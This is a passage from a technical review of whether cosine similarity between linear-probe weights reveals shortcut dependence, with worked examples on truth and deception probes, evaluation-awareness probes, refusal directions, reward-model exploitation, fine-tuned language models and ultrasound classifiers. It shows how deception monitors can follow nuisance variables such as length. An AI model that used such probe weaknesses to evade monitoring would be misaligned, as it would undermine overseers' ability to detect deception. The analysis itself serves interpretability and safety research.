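which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as z grows. Both this expression and the AUROC rise fastest near s = 0 and flatten as s increases. The two curves bend in such similar ways that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Its slope at the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

The limit s/√(4 + s²) equals the correlation between a score and a yes/no label whose two values are equally common. If the second probe separates its texts almost perfectly, its score is nearly the same as the label, so the first probe's correlation with that score is close to its correlation with the label. The table applies the formulas to three of the AUROCs from the first study and to three round values of s.

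| Gap s | AUROC | Correlation | Corresponding result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.82 | 0.28 | −0.38 | Expectation-inverted probe on the five kinds of truth |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.18 | Sycophancy probe on definitions |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | |
| 3.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 | Definitional probe on empirical facts |

So two pairs of probes with ordinary cosines near zero would have score correlations of about 0.85 and 0.18, provided that the assumptions hold.

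This account also makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. The follow-up computes the Mahalanobis cosine on one half of the texts and the AUROC on the other half. The researchers' estimates of z, all above 20, come from the training half, where some direction will almost always separate the texts perfectly because there are fewer texts than dimensions. An AUROC of 0.99 on new texts requires an s of only 3.3, so overfitting probably explains much of the size of these estimates. On the training half, the second probe's score is therefore close to the label. Comparing the two measures then amounts to checking that a probe whose score correlates with the labels on half the texts also ranks the other half well. The result is useful evidence against the ordinary cosine, but we learn little from it about how the model represents truth.

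The straight line fits less well when its assumptions fail. R² drops to 0.79 on the truth data if the second probe is a difference of means, which can be far from the best possible probe. It drops to 0.83 if the covariance matrix describes only the variation within classes, because the Mahalanobis cosine then equals s/z and no longer flattens along with the AUROC. In simulations, it drops to 0.84 when the two classes have very unequal sizes and to 0.67 when even the best probe separates them poorly. These failures affect only the conversion from correlation to AUROC.

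The method also has the drawback that the researcher needs labelled examples from the second dataset to compute the reference probe, and can use those labels to measure the AUROC directly.

### Truth and what the user expects

In the five ordinary truth datasets, the nuisance variable is whether a statement is what the user expects, which doesn't depend on the statement's wording. In four of them, the prompt asks the model for a fact, so true statements meet the expectation and false ones don't. A probe trained on these data could follow either variable. The expectation-inverted dataset reverses the relationship by asking for dishonest statements, so false statements meet the expectation and count as honest.

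On the inverted dataset, a score that followed only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, because it would rank every true statement as more honest than every false one. A score that followed only the user's expectation would have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on the ordinary datasets reached about 0.55, which could mean that their scores mix the two variables in similar amounts or that they pick up neither under the unfamiliar prompt.

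Transfer in the other direction gives a clearer result. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on the inverted dataset and tested it on the ordinary ones, its AUROC was about 0.28, so it ranked the false statement above the true one in about 72 percent of true-false pairs. The probe had learned, at least in part, to treat falsehood as a sign of honesty, because that rule worked on its training data.

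Neither type of dataset can separate truth from expectation on its own, because within each type one determines the other. This is no longer so when the two types are combined. A probe trained on all domains together did well on every dataset. No weighted sum of literal truth and prompt type could do this, because the effect of truth on the label changes sign with the prompt. The activations must therefore contain something else that a linear probe can read, such as whether a statement does what the prompt asked. On the inverted dataset, the probe scores literally false statements as more honest than literally true ones, although the researchers describe it as evidence for a general truth direction.

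### Claims of independence that rest on small cosines

Several studies have concluded from small cosines between probes that a model represents truth or correctness separately for each task. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic-regression probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven question datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of tasks had cosines below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal, though this is a loose threshold in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so cosine explained about 35 percent of the variation in transfer. Ying and colleagues attribute this moderate correlation to the use of cosine as the measure. Their own results make this plausible, but they come from different datasets.

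As further evidence, Azizian and colleagues trained sparse probes, whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15 percent of the coordinates they used. But low overlap, like a low cosine, does not show that the probes' scores are unrelated. In the two-dimensional example, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no coordinate in common, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.71. When several coordinates vary together, a sparse probe may use only one of them, so two probes can use different coordinates that contain the same information.

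Azizian and colleagues' conclusion that these probes often fail on new tasks doesn't depend on the geometry, because they measured the failures directly as losses in AUROC. They also tried to build a probe for each task as a weighted sum of the probes for the other six, but it performed worse than a probe trained on the task itself. These tests show that the probes they found for the other tasks are not enough, but the model may still have a direction that works for all tasks, which separate training could fail to find. When they trained one probe on all seven tasks, it performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes.

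*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) calls a similar pattern in five models "task-orthogonality". No cosine between the directions for science questions, biology questions and a test of common misconceptions was above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value. The researchers also measured how well the direction for science questions works on other tasks, which is better evidence of task dependence than the cosines.

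When Li and colleagues compared their six probes for states such as evaluation awareness and perceived risk, the two probes in a pair could come from different layers. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the best probe for computational effort was at layer 4 and the best for the intended audience was at layer 18. These two probes take different activations as input, so the cosine between their weights doesn't correspond to a correlation under any single covariance matrix.

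The smallest model had the lowest cosines, all below 0.08. Its probes were also among the worst, with an average accuracy of 63 percent and one probe at chance level. A probe that has learned nothing has roughly random weights, so one would expect near-zero cosines in this model whether or not the six states are independent.

The dominance of one direction in the raw differences of means suggests the opposite, although one or two unusually large differences could also produce it. Applying each probe to the prompts for the other five states would settle the matter. For example, one could check whether the evaluation-awareness score rises when a prompt calls a task safety-critical. The published transfer tests apply each probe only to new questions for the same state, on which the four Qwen models averaged between 68 and 94 percent accuracy. Because the new prompts reuse the original framing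 templates, a probe that had learned the templates' wording would also pass.

Li and colleagues also added all six weight vectors to the activations at once. In the 30-billion-parameter model, five of the six behavioural measures moved in the predicted direction. But the test used only 16 questions, and if each measure were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of six would move as predicted about 11 percent of the time. A single change in style can also move more than one measure. Short answers raise the measures for both computational effort and intentionality, and section headings raise those for evaluation awareness and self-assessed capability.

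The study's results still support the claims that linear probes distinguish the six kinds of prompt in the larger models and that some of the directions affect behaviour. In the 30-billion-parameter model, for instance, steering towards less computational effort shortened answers from 680 to 491 words with no loss of accuracy on 16 questions.

### Orthogonal directions under intervention

If w and n have zero cosine similarity, moving the activations along w at one layer does not change the score n·x at that layer. It may still change the score at later layers, because they process the changed activations through nonlinear steps that can alter what they write along n.

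Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied this effect with directions that control whether a model refuses harmful requests. They found that orthogonal directions can still interact under ablation, which subtracts from each activation vector its component along a direction. They introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected across the layers. They still found several refusal directions that meet this criterion.

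Dependence under intervention differs from correlation between scores. Two scores can be correlated across texts because the activations along their directions vary together, even if intervening on one direction would leave the other unchanged. Ablating one direction can also affect another whose scores were uncorrelated with it on ordinary texts. Correlation across texts is the relevant measure of whether a deception score follows text length, because nobody intervenes on the activations when the probe is in use.

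### Replacing one truth probe with a length probe

These comparisons are all between probes for truth, correctness or a model's internal states, and none includes a probe for a nuisance variable such as length. But the covariance formula doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so the same calculation applies if w is a truth probe and n is a length probe. If the length probe separates long from short texts almost perfectly and the other assumptions hold, the table also shows how strongly the truth score follows length. With a correlation of 0.45 between the two scores, the truth score would be higher for a random long text than for a random short one 76 percent of the time.

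Such a correlation wouldn't prove that the truth probe uses a shortcut, because the true statements in these texts may be longer than the false ones. To control for this, the researcher can use the within-class covariance, although it was the wrong choice for predicting AUROC. If the researcher computes it among texts that share a truth label, the formula gives the correlation between the two scores with truth held fixed.

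## Cosine similarity as a shortcut test in fine-tuned language models and medical imaging

A high cosine between task weights and shortcut weights can help to find a shortcut, although orthogonal weights don't rule one out. In two studies, researchers built shortcuts into the training data of neural networks and reported that this cosine rose when a network learned the shortcut. Both studies trained the networks themselves on the task, so their results are mainly about what a network relies on.

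### Planted shortcuts in two small language models

Singh fine-tuned (trained further) Gemma 3 1B Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B on two tasks. The first was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. Singh added two artificial shortcuts to it, one based on capitalization and one on a speaker prefix. The second was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its shortcut, the number of words the two sentences share, occurs naturally in the data.

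The capitalization shortcut lowered accuracy the most. When 99 percent of the training examples followed it, Llama's accuracy on shortcut-free texts was 49.0 percent, no better than guessing, compared with 93.2 percent after training without the shortcut. Gemma's accuracy fell from 91.8 to 60.2 percent.

During fine-tuning, Singh tracked the absolute cosine between the weights of the task and shortcut probes, which he calls CDRE. For capitalization, the plots show deep-layer values of roughly 0.26 to 0.28 in Llama and 0.31 to 0.34 in Gemma. For the speaker prefix, which did less damage, the values were between about 0.08 and 0.15. The activations contained the prefix just as clearly, since the prefix probes were perfect or nearly so. CDRE therefore distinguished the two planted shortcuts, which the shortcut probe's accuracy could not do.

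A plausible reason is that fine-tuning changes the activations as well as the weights applied to them. If capitalization almost always goes with one label, the model can reduce its training error by moving the activations of capitalized texts in the direction it uses to predict that label. A sentiment probe and a capitalization probe will then both put weight on this direction. The cosine similarity also takes little compute to measure, because it requires only activations and linear probes, and Singh reports that it sometimes rose before accuracy fell.

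### The penalty and the speaker prefix

Singh also added an entanglement penalty to the training objective. In practice, it penalizes the correlation between the activations' projections onto the two probe directions, not the cosine between the probes' weights. These projections equal the probes' scores up to constant factors, so any benefit is evidence that decorrelating the scores helps, and only indirect evidence for the cosine.

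The table compares the penalty with Just Train Twice, which trains a model once and then retrains it with more weight on the examples it got wrong. All values are percentages or percentage points at a shortcut ratio of 99 percent. The gap is accuracy on texts with the shortcut minus accuracy on texts without it.

| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy | Gap | Gap with penalty | Gap with Just Train Twice |
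|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama | 69.6 | 30.2 | 20.3 | 32.0 |
| Capitalization | Gemma | 61.2 | 37.4 | 27.3 | 36.1 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 15.0 | 4.8 | 14.1 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 11.6 |

The penalty narrowed the gap considerably for capitalization and word overlap, where Just Train Twice did little. Singh attributes this to models with an easy shortcut making too few errors for Just Train Twice's second round of training. Llama misclassified only 7 of 10,000 examples in the capitalization data. The penalty doesn't depend on such errors because it is based on probes.

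The size of the benefit is uncertain. The penalty raised clean accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four capitalization and word-overlap runs, which would be an unusual coincidence. The plots of additional random seeds are labeled "illustrative". Llama's clean accuracy without the penalty is 69.6 percent here but 49.0 percent in the earlier comparison at the same shortcut ratio, a difference about twice as large as the reported gain.

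For the speaker prefix, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points in both models. The gaps of 14.0 and 11.5 points are almost as large as those for word overlap, which Singh counts as harmful, yet Singh treats the prefix as a negative control, a shortcut with little harm to repair. Adding Llama's gap to its clean accuracy gives 100 percent on texts with the prefix, compared with 93.2 percent after training without a shortcut. The model can hardly have gained those points from the sentiment of the texts, so it must have used the prefix. Just Train Twice also narrowed both gaps, so some of the dependence was removable.

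The cosine also did not predict where the penalty would work. In Llama, it was about 0.10 to 0.15 for word overlap and 0.09 to 0.15 for the prefix, yet the penalty removed two thirds of the word-overlap gap and none of the prefix gap. These cosines are low but not negligible, since about 0.02 would be expected by chance for vectors with Llama's 2,048 coordinates.

In the prefix runs, the model therefore relies on a shortcut even though the cosine between the probes is low. Testing whether the sentiment probe also relies on it would require comparing the probe's scores with and without the prefix on texts of the same sentiment.

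### Scanner models in ultrasound images

Hospitals use different ultrasound scanners, and a network that diagnoses patients from the images may learn to recognize the scanner instead of the condition. Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2026) check for this with a version of the cosine test in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*. The last layer of an image network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of activations, as a linear probe does. Wong and colleagues freeze the network, train a new last layer (a head) to predict the scanner, and compare its weights with those of the clinical head.

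The researchers first applied the method to a ResNet50 network that classifies images of a fetus into four standard views (head, abdomen, femur and thorax). The new head could predict the scanner from the frozen activations with an AUROC of 0.914, but its weights had consistently low cosines with those for the four views. The cosines stayed low when they trained a network on both tasks together, which raised the AUROC for the scanner to 0.997. They concluded that the network encodes the scanner without using it to identify the view.

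Two smaller datasets served to validate the method. The balanced one had 300 images of each view from each of three scanners. In the biased one, most images of a view came from a single scanner, for example 700 of the 1,000 femur images. The cosines stayed within the chance range for the balanced data and rose for the biased data, most clearly in the network that learned both tasks.

This shows that the cosine responds to an imbalance in the training data. It doesn't show that the network used the scanner to identify the view, because the scanner head may instead have learned to use the view. In the biased data, someone who knows only the view can guess the scanner correctly for 70 percent of the images, compared with 43 percent for always guessing the most common scanner. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish between the two shortcuts.

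In the imbalanced example with orthogonal shifts u for deception and v for length, the clean deception probe has weights u and ignores length completely. But a difference-of-means length probe trained on all the texts has weights v + 0.5u, so its cosine with the clean deception probe is 0.45. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore advises training the nuisance classifier on examples from a single class. Here, that gives a length probe with weights v, whose cosine is 0 with the clean deception probe and still 0.45 with the entangled one, u + 0.5v.

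The validation also lacks an independent measure of reliance on the scanner. Wong and colleagues report view accuracy of 99.0 percent on the balanced data and 98.3 percent on the biased data, but they don't compare scores for the same view across scanners. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which audits image classifiers by another method, has a more convincing validation. The researchers trained ten skin-lesion models with increasing amounts of a microscope artifact that indicated melanoma, and measured how much of each model's accuracy depended on it. Their importance measure for the artifact rose with this dependence. The measure stayed near zero for a timestamp that the model had not learned to use, even when the timestamp was strongly correlated with the artifact in the audit images.

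Another difficulty is estimating the cosine similarity expected by chance. Wong and colleagues used cosines between heads for unrelated tasks, which formed a narrow distribution around zero. But those heads came from separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not correspond, so the distribution doesn't show what values to expect from two heads that read the same activations.

### A preterm-birth model

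Wong and colleagues then examined SA-SonoNet, an existing model that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its weights had moderate cosine similarity to those for cervical length, an established clinical sign of risk, and to those for pixel spacing, which the model receives as an input. Their similarity to the weights for the scanner was weak. Wong and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model uses clinical information and doesn't rely on the scanner.

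The highest cosine the paper discusses was for the baby's birth weight, but that head had an accuracy of only 21.4 percent and an AUROC of 0.61. The paper calls this cosine "functionally meaningless" because the activations contain little information about birth weight. A similar caution applies to the low cosine for the scanner, whose head had an AUROC of 0.77 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 30.4 percent. If a head predicts the scanner poorly, its weights represent the scanner poorly, and their cosine with the preterm weights may be low whether or not the preterm score follows the scanner.

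SA-SonoNet is also an unusually simple example of how a model's scores can depend on the scanner even when its weights are orthogonal to the scanner head's. Its last step averages 252 activations, so each has the same weight. Before any projection, the cosine between these weights and the scanner head's weights is therefore zero whenever the scanner head's weights sum to zero. Even then, the average, which determines the preterm score, can be higher for images from one scanner than for images from another.

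### Projection onto the main components

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* projects all weight vectors onto the principal components of the activations before taking cosines. It keeps enough components to cover 99 percent of the variance, and at least 50. In tests with 10 to 2,048 components (the full set), the cosines were unstable across random seeds with few components and slightly lower with nearly all of them. The slight drop fits Ying and colleagues' explanation that thousands of low-variance directions can hide an alignment between probes.

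Projection removes the directions with the least variance but treats the rest equally, however much their variances differ. In the two-dimensional example, where the deception probe (1, 0) and the length probe (0, 1) have correlated scores, the components have variances of 2.62 and 0.38. The smaller one accounts for 13 percent of the total, so the 99 percent rule keeps both. The projection then only rotates the coordinates, which preserves angles, so the cosine between the probes stays at zero.

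In the new coordinates, the deception probe is (0.85, −0.53) and the length probe is (0.53, 0.85). Their dot product is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, because the agreement along the first component cancels the disagreement along the second. This calculation leaves out the variance of each component. Multiplying each product by the variance of its component gives the covariance of the scores, 1.17 − 0.17 = 1. Dividing that by the product of the scores' standard deviations gives their correlation, 0.71. This correlation is the Mahalanobis cosine, which reduces the influence of low-variance directions without a cutoff.

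A variance cutoff can also discard directions that a head relies on. If the head's weights are ten times larger along the discarded directions, the 1 percent of variance there contributes about as much to its score as the other 99 percent. *Pretty Linear Liars*, whose theory explains why probes put weight on low-variance directions, does not assume that the directions a network uses have high variance. It suggests instead identifying noise by a covariance with the target that is no larger than sampling error would produce and that doesn't recur in a new sample of prompts.

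### What to check in the scores

A high cosine is a good reason to suspect a shortcut if both probes are accurate, the nuisance probe is fitted to examples of a single class, and a comparable model trained on balanced data has a lower cosine. The scores still need to be tested. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) applies similar reasoning to images. If a model uses a shortcut, the ranking of image regions by their importance to the model should be similar to the ranking for a classifier of the sensitive attribute. But two classifiers can also rely on the same region because it contains evidence for both variables.

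A low cosine supports much less, because the score can depend on the scanner even when the cosine is zero. If a model performs poorly on a new scanner despite a low cosine, shortcut learning may still be the cause, although Wong and colleagues say their method rules it out. They had scanner and outcome labels, so they could have compared the preterm scores across scanners, separately for term and preterm births. A difference within either group would have revealed a dependence that comparing the weights can miss.

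The same idea works for yes/no predictions. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers by selecting texts that contain a cue but not the label that usually goes with it. It then tests whether the classifier predicts that label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue. For Singh's speaker prefix, this would mean checking whether a prefix that usually accompanies positive reviews makes the model label negative reviews as positive more often.

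*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) plotted both the internal features and the logits of a chest X-ray model for 3,000 patients. Biological sex was clearly visible along the main component of the features, but the logits showed no obvious pattern by sex or race. A plot of the logits is more relevant to the model's predictions than a cosine similarity, but a modest shift can be hard to see in it. Comparing average logits among patients with the same diagnosis would measure such a shift.

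For a linear score, the dot product of the weights with the encoding direction gives the same shift. *HARVE* (2026) studies reward models, which score a language model's responses with a linear head, and estimates the average change in activations from a good response to one that exploits the reward model's weaknesses. It uses only pairs in which the exploitative response scored higher, so the dot product of this change with the head's weights must be positive. Selecting pairs this way is reasonable for choosing a direction to remove, but a test for a shortcut would have to include all the pairs.

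Comparing scores can also mislead if other variables change along with the nuisance. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, the unfairness score had a correlation of −0.76 with response length over all responses, but this came from differences between the study's conditions, which had different prompts and average lengths that differed by a factor of about 38. Within one condition, the correlation was −0.03. Responses in that condition averaged only 10 tokens, so this result doesn't show how the score would behave over a wide range of lengths. A comparison of scanners would also have to rule out such differences if the scanners belong to hospitals with different patients.

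## Sentiment and occupation probes tested at a fixed target

The most direct test for a shortcut compares the scores of texts that share a target label. It requires labels for both the target and the nuisance variable, but it doesn't use the probe's weights at all. The researcher takes four steps:

1. Score texts from outside the training data, and keep the scores as numbers instead of converting them to yes or no.
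2. Compute the correlation between the scores and the nuisance variable over all the texts.
3. Compute it again, separately for the texts that have the target and those that don't.
4. Check whether the correlations within the two classes are larger than chance would produce.

A correlation within a class is fixed-target dependence, because the target can't explain differences between texts that have the same target label.

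### Why the raw correlation is not enough

Suppose the target T and the nuisance variable N are each +1 or −1, half the texts have T = 1, and N agrees with T in 90 percent of each class. The product TN is 1 for 90 percent of the texts and −1 for the rest, so it averages 0.8. Since both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is also 0.8. A perfect probe, whose score is T, therefore has a correlation of 0.8 with N even though it does not use N.

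On the same texts, the entangled score T + 0.5N has a correlation of 0.91 with N, which is not much higher than the correlation between T and N. Within a class, the two scores are easy to tell apart because T is constant apart from noise, while T + 0.5N rises by 1 whenever N goes from −1 to +1. The raw correlation can also understate how much a score depends on N. In the imbalanced example, the score 2T − N had no overall correlation with length, although long texts scored lower than short ones with the same target.

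*The First Token Knows* (2026) applies this reasoning to a hallucination detector based on a model's confidence in the first token of its answer. The correlation between confidence and answer length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident, so the researchers removed the linear effect of correctness from both variables. On the question set PopQA, the correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 for a Llama model and from −0.13 to −0.03 for a Mistral model. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for both models, so correctness doesn't explain the whole relationship there.

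When the target has only two values, removing its linear effect means subtracting each class's average. The resulting correlation pools both classes, so it can be zero if length raises the score in one class and lowers it in the other. Reporting a separate correlation for each class avoids this.

A within-class correlation also depends on how common each value of the nuisance is. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to T + 0.5N, the score's correlation with N within a class is 0.71 when N is evenly split, but 0.51 when N agrees with T in 90 percent of the texts, because N then varies less within a class. The AUROC for N within a class is 0.92 in both cases, so the AUROC is easier to compare across datasets.

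### Comparing the result with chance

With 100 texts in a class, a correlation of 0.1 in either direction is common by chance. To check for this, the researcher can shuffle the nuisance labels within each class and recompute the correlation, for example 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. The shuffling has to stay within classes to preserve the link between N and T. Otherwise the perfect probe's raw correlation of 0.8 would look like evidence of a shortcut.

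This doesn't work for a graded target such as a test score, because few examples have exactly the same value. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, instead estimates how the nuisance variable is distributed at each value of the target. The test then draws permutations that fit this distribution, so the shuffled nuisance variable keeps its relationship with the target but loses any further relationship with the predictions. The test requires only the predictions and the two sets of labels, without retraining the model.

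Spisak warns against using partial correlation for this purpose, even in its rank-based form, because slightly nonlinear relationships or non-normal data make its p-values unreliable. Nonlinearity matters less for a yes/no target, because the two class averages fully describe the target's effect on the average score. Spisak's test found previously unreported confounders in models trained on brain scans of 1,865 people, in several cases even after standard corrections.

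*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* uses this test together with a companion test of whether the nuisance variable fully accounts for the predictions. A low p-value in the first test is evidence that the predictions depend on the nuisance variable at a fixed target, while a low p-value in the companion test is evidence that they also depend on something else. An entangled score such as T + 0.5N would get a low p-value in both. With enough texts, even a trivial dependence gives a low p-value, so the researcher should also report how large the dependence is.

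A dependence at a fixed target may still come from a third variable. For instance, negative reviews that contain "not" may express milder opinions than other negative reviews, and a good sentiment score should reflect that. Conversely, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) points out that a score can be independent of a nuisance variable in the data and still respond to it. This can happen when the data omit a common cause of the nuisance and the text. The paper calls this a fundamental restriction of observational data. Changing the nuisance in a text and rescoring it gives more direct evidence of whether the score responds to the nuisance.

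### Klein's four pairs of variables

Klein combines both kinds of test in four settings. The restaurant reviews come with edits written by people. In the other settings, the language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the edits.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance variable | Nuisance edits | Accepted by both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
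| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | 1,083 | 68% |

The probes use activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the tokens of each text. Klein fitted ten standard probes at each of seven layers, or 70 per setting and model: a difference of means, logistic regressions with five penalties, and four versions of partial least squares, which regresses on a few directions chosen for their covariance with the label. The nuisance agreed with the target in 50, 70 or 90 percent of the training texts.

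Klein grades each probe by its AUROC for the target on new texts with the same agreement rate, and adds three measures of its dependence on the nuisance:

- Leakage is the distance of the score's AUROC for the nuisance from 0.5, computed within each target class and averaged over the two. Taking the distance first prevents opposite effects in the two classes from cancelling.
- Conflict accuracy is the AUROC for the target on texts where the nuisance points the wrong way, such as male nurses and female surgeons. A value below 0.5 means that the score ranks these texts mostly by the nuisance.
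- The nuisance shift is the average change in the score when an edit changes only the nuisance, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A shift of 0 means no net effect, and a shift of 1 means that the edit moves the score as far as a change of target class would.

Each measure can miss something. In the first deception example, the noiseless score is T + 0.5N, with both variables coded as 0 or 1. Leakage is 0.5, its maximum, but it would be the same for T + 0.01N because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Conflict accuracy is 1 because a deceptive short text still scores higher than an honest long one. Only the nuisance shift, 0.5, measures the size of the dependence. Klein also notes that a score of −N would have perfect conflict accuracy, so this measure is a stress test and not proof that a probe is valid.

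In the biographies, gpt-oss-120b swapped only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In the product reviews, it replaced only phrases, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails" to remove a negation. Two language models then compared the texts in each pair without knowing which one had been edited or what the edit was meant to change. Klein kept a pair only if both models found that the target was unchanged, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. For the restaurant reviews and biographies, both models also had to find that the nuisance had changed. For the product reviews, Klein checked this with a word list, and both models had to find that the opinion was equally strong in the two texts.

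Placebo edits replace neutral words with synonyms, which should change neither variable, so they measure how much rewording alone moves a score. The median absolute shift was between 0.01 and 0.06.

### Equally accurate probes with different shifts

On the restaurant reviews with 90 percent agreement, the best Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to it. Their nuisance shifts ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. For some of them, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the service score most of the way to the other class. The equivalent Gemma probes had shifts of 0.25 to 0.63. In the biographies, 65 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best, and gender edits produced shifts of 0.09 to 0.42 in them.

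The table shows how the shifts grew with the agreement rate in training. It covers all standard Qwen probes with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best, a somewhat larger group than the statistically equivalent probes.

| Target and nuisance | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Occupation, gender | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
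| Sentiment, negation | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, first person | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

Ninety percent agreement is realistic for the biographies, in which 85 percent of surgeons are men and 91 percent of nurses are women. The natural rates in the restaurant data are 80 and 73 percent, closer to the middle column. A probe trained on an ordinary sample of these reviews would probably have a large shift, but smaller than the headline figures.

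Qwen restaurant probes with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on ordinary test texts had a conflict accuracy between 0.44 and 0.69, measured on reviews that praised the food and criticized the service, or the reverse. Some of them therefore did worse than guessing on the reviews for which someone would want a separate service score.

In the last two rows, Klein gave both nuisances the same 90 percent agreement with the target, and the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person but only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. In natural product reviews, negation is more closely tied to sentiment. It occurs in 64 percent of negative reviews and 30 percent of positive ones, while first-person references are about equally common in both. The dependence therefore came from the correlation in the probe's own training data, and the model's earlier exposure to natural reviews did not prevent it.

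To test whether picking the most accurate probe would avoid the problem, Klein computed the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance shift among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC. At 90 percent agreement, it ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews in Gemma to +0.38 for biographies in the same model. In five of the eight combinations of setting and model it was −0.26 or lower, meaning that more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to the nuisance variable. For the biographies the tendency was reversed. These correlations are rough descriptions because many of the probes differ only in the size of a penalty and are not independent.

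Checking that a probe responds to its target doesn't show whether it also follows the nuisance variable either. Klein also edited what restaurant reviews said about the service, and every near-best probe responded fully, with shifts between 0.84 and 1.19. The same probes had food shifts from −0.10 to 0.89.

### Overlapping encoding directions

Training on data with 50 percent agreement removed most of the directional effect, but some restaurant probes still had shifts of up to 0.28. These shifts come partly from how the activations encode the two sentiments. Klein estimated the direction in which the activations move when service sentiment changes, and the direction in which they move when food sentiment changes with service held fixed. The cosine between these two encoding directions was between 0.65 and 0.83, which is unsurprising because both variables are opinions about the same meal.

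If service moves the activations by u and food moves them by v, a difference-of-means probe trained on balanced data has weights along u. A food edit then changes its score by u·v, and the gap between the service classes is u·u. The nuisance shift is the ratio of the two:

u·v / u·u = cos(u, v) × |v| / |u|

This is the situation in the two-dimensional example, where u = (1, 0), v = (1, 1) and the shift is 1, so changing the length moves the score as far as changing the target does. On the restaurant reviews, Klein predicted the shifts of the difference-of-means probes from the geometry with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression was much less affected by the overlap. A logistic probe chosen by its accuracy on development data had a shift of 0.13 for Qwen and about 0 for Gemma.

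Noise can remove this advantage. In synthetic data with 256 dimensions and a weak signal, Klein increased the overlap between the two directions while keeping the training data balanced. Every standard probe's shift, including those of the logistic probes, rose by 0.83 to 0.87, while AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

These cosines compare encoding directions. Klein doesn't report the cosines between the weights of target and nuisance probes, so we can't tell from the study how many of the sensitive probes would have passed a cosine check on their weights.

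### Testing each probe on every concept

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested each of their probes on the labels of all the others. They generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They then trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each value, such as past tense or positive sentiment, on the middle layer of Pythia-70M and of Gemma-2-2B. Each probe had near-perfect accuracy on its own label and chance accuracy on labels for other concepts.

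This result is reassuring, but accuracy is too coarse to rule out a score that mixes T and N. If T and N are independent and coded as ±1, the score T + 0.5N is positive exactly when T is 1. Thresholding it at zero therefore predicts T with 100% accuracy and N with 50%, which is the ideal pattern in an accuracy matrix. But the score has a correlation of 0.45 with N, and within each class of T it separates the two values of N perfectly. A matrix of correlations between scores and labels would show this dependence on N.

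Mueller and colleagues computed the correlation between each probe's score and its own label on test sentences in which the concepts were independent. They repeated this as they raised the correlation between two concepts in the training data, such as scientific topics and positive sentiment. The average correlation between score and label held steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then declined. A growing contribution from the other concept would cause such a decline, because a score of T + αN has a correlation of 1/√(1 + α²) with T. Noise would also cause one, so distinguishing the two would require the score's correlation with the other concept's label.

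The same study also gives a reason not to draw conclusions about the model from correlations. Mueller and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose activations into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. These features mostly predicted one concept each. But when the researchers increased the feature for one concept during processing, the effect on that concept was on average smaller than the combined effect on the others. Interactions between features can't explain this, because the effects of two features added up almost exactly.

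### Effects that cancel

Individual scores can change even when the average shift is near zero. For the median Qwen probe trained on balanced restaurant reviews, food edits changed the service score by 0.07 on average, but the average absolute change was 0.25 because the score rose for some reviews and fell for others. Comparing average service scores between restaurants with good and bad food might therefore be safe, but the score of a single review could still be off by a quarter of the gap between the classes.

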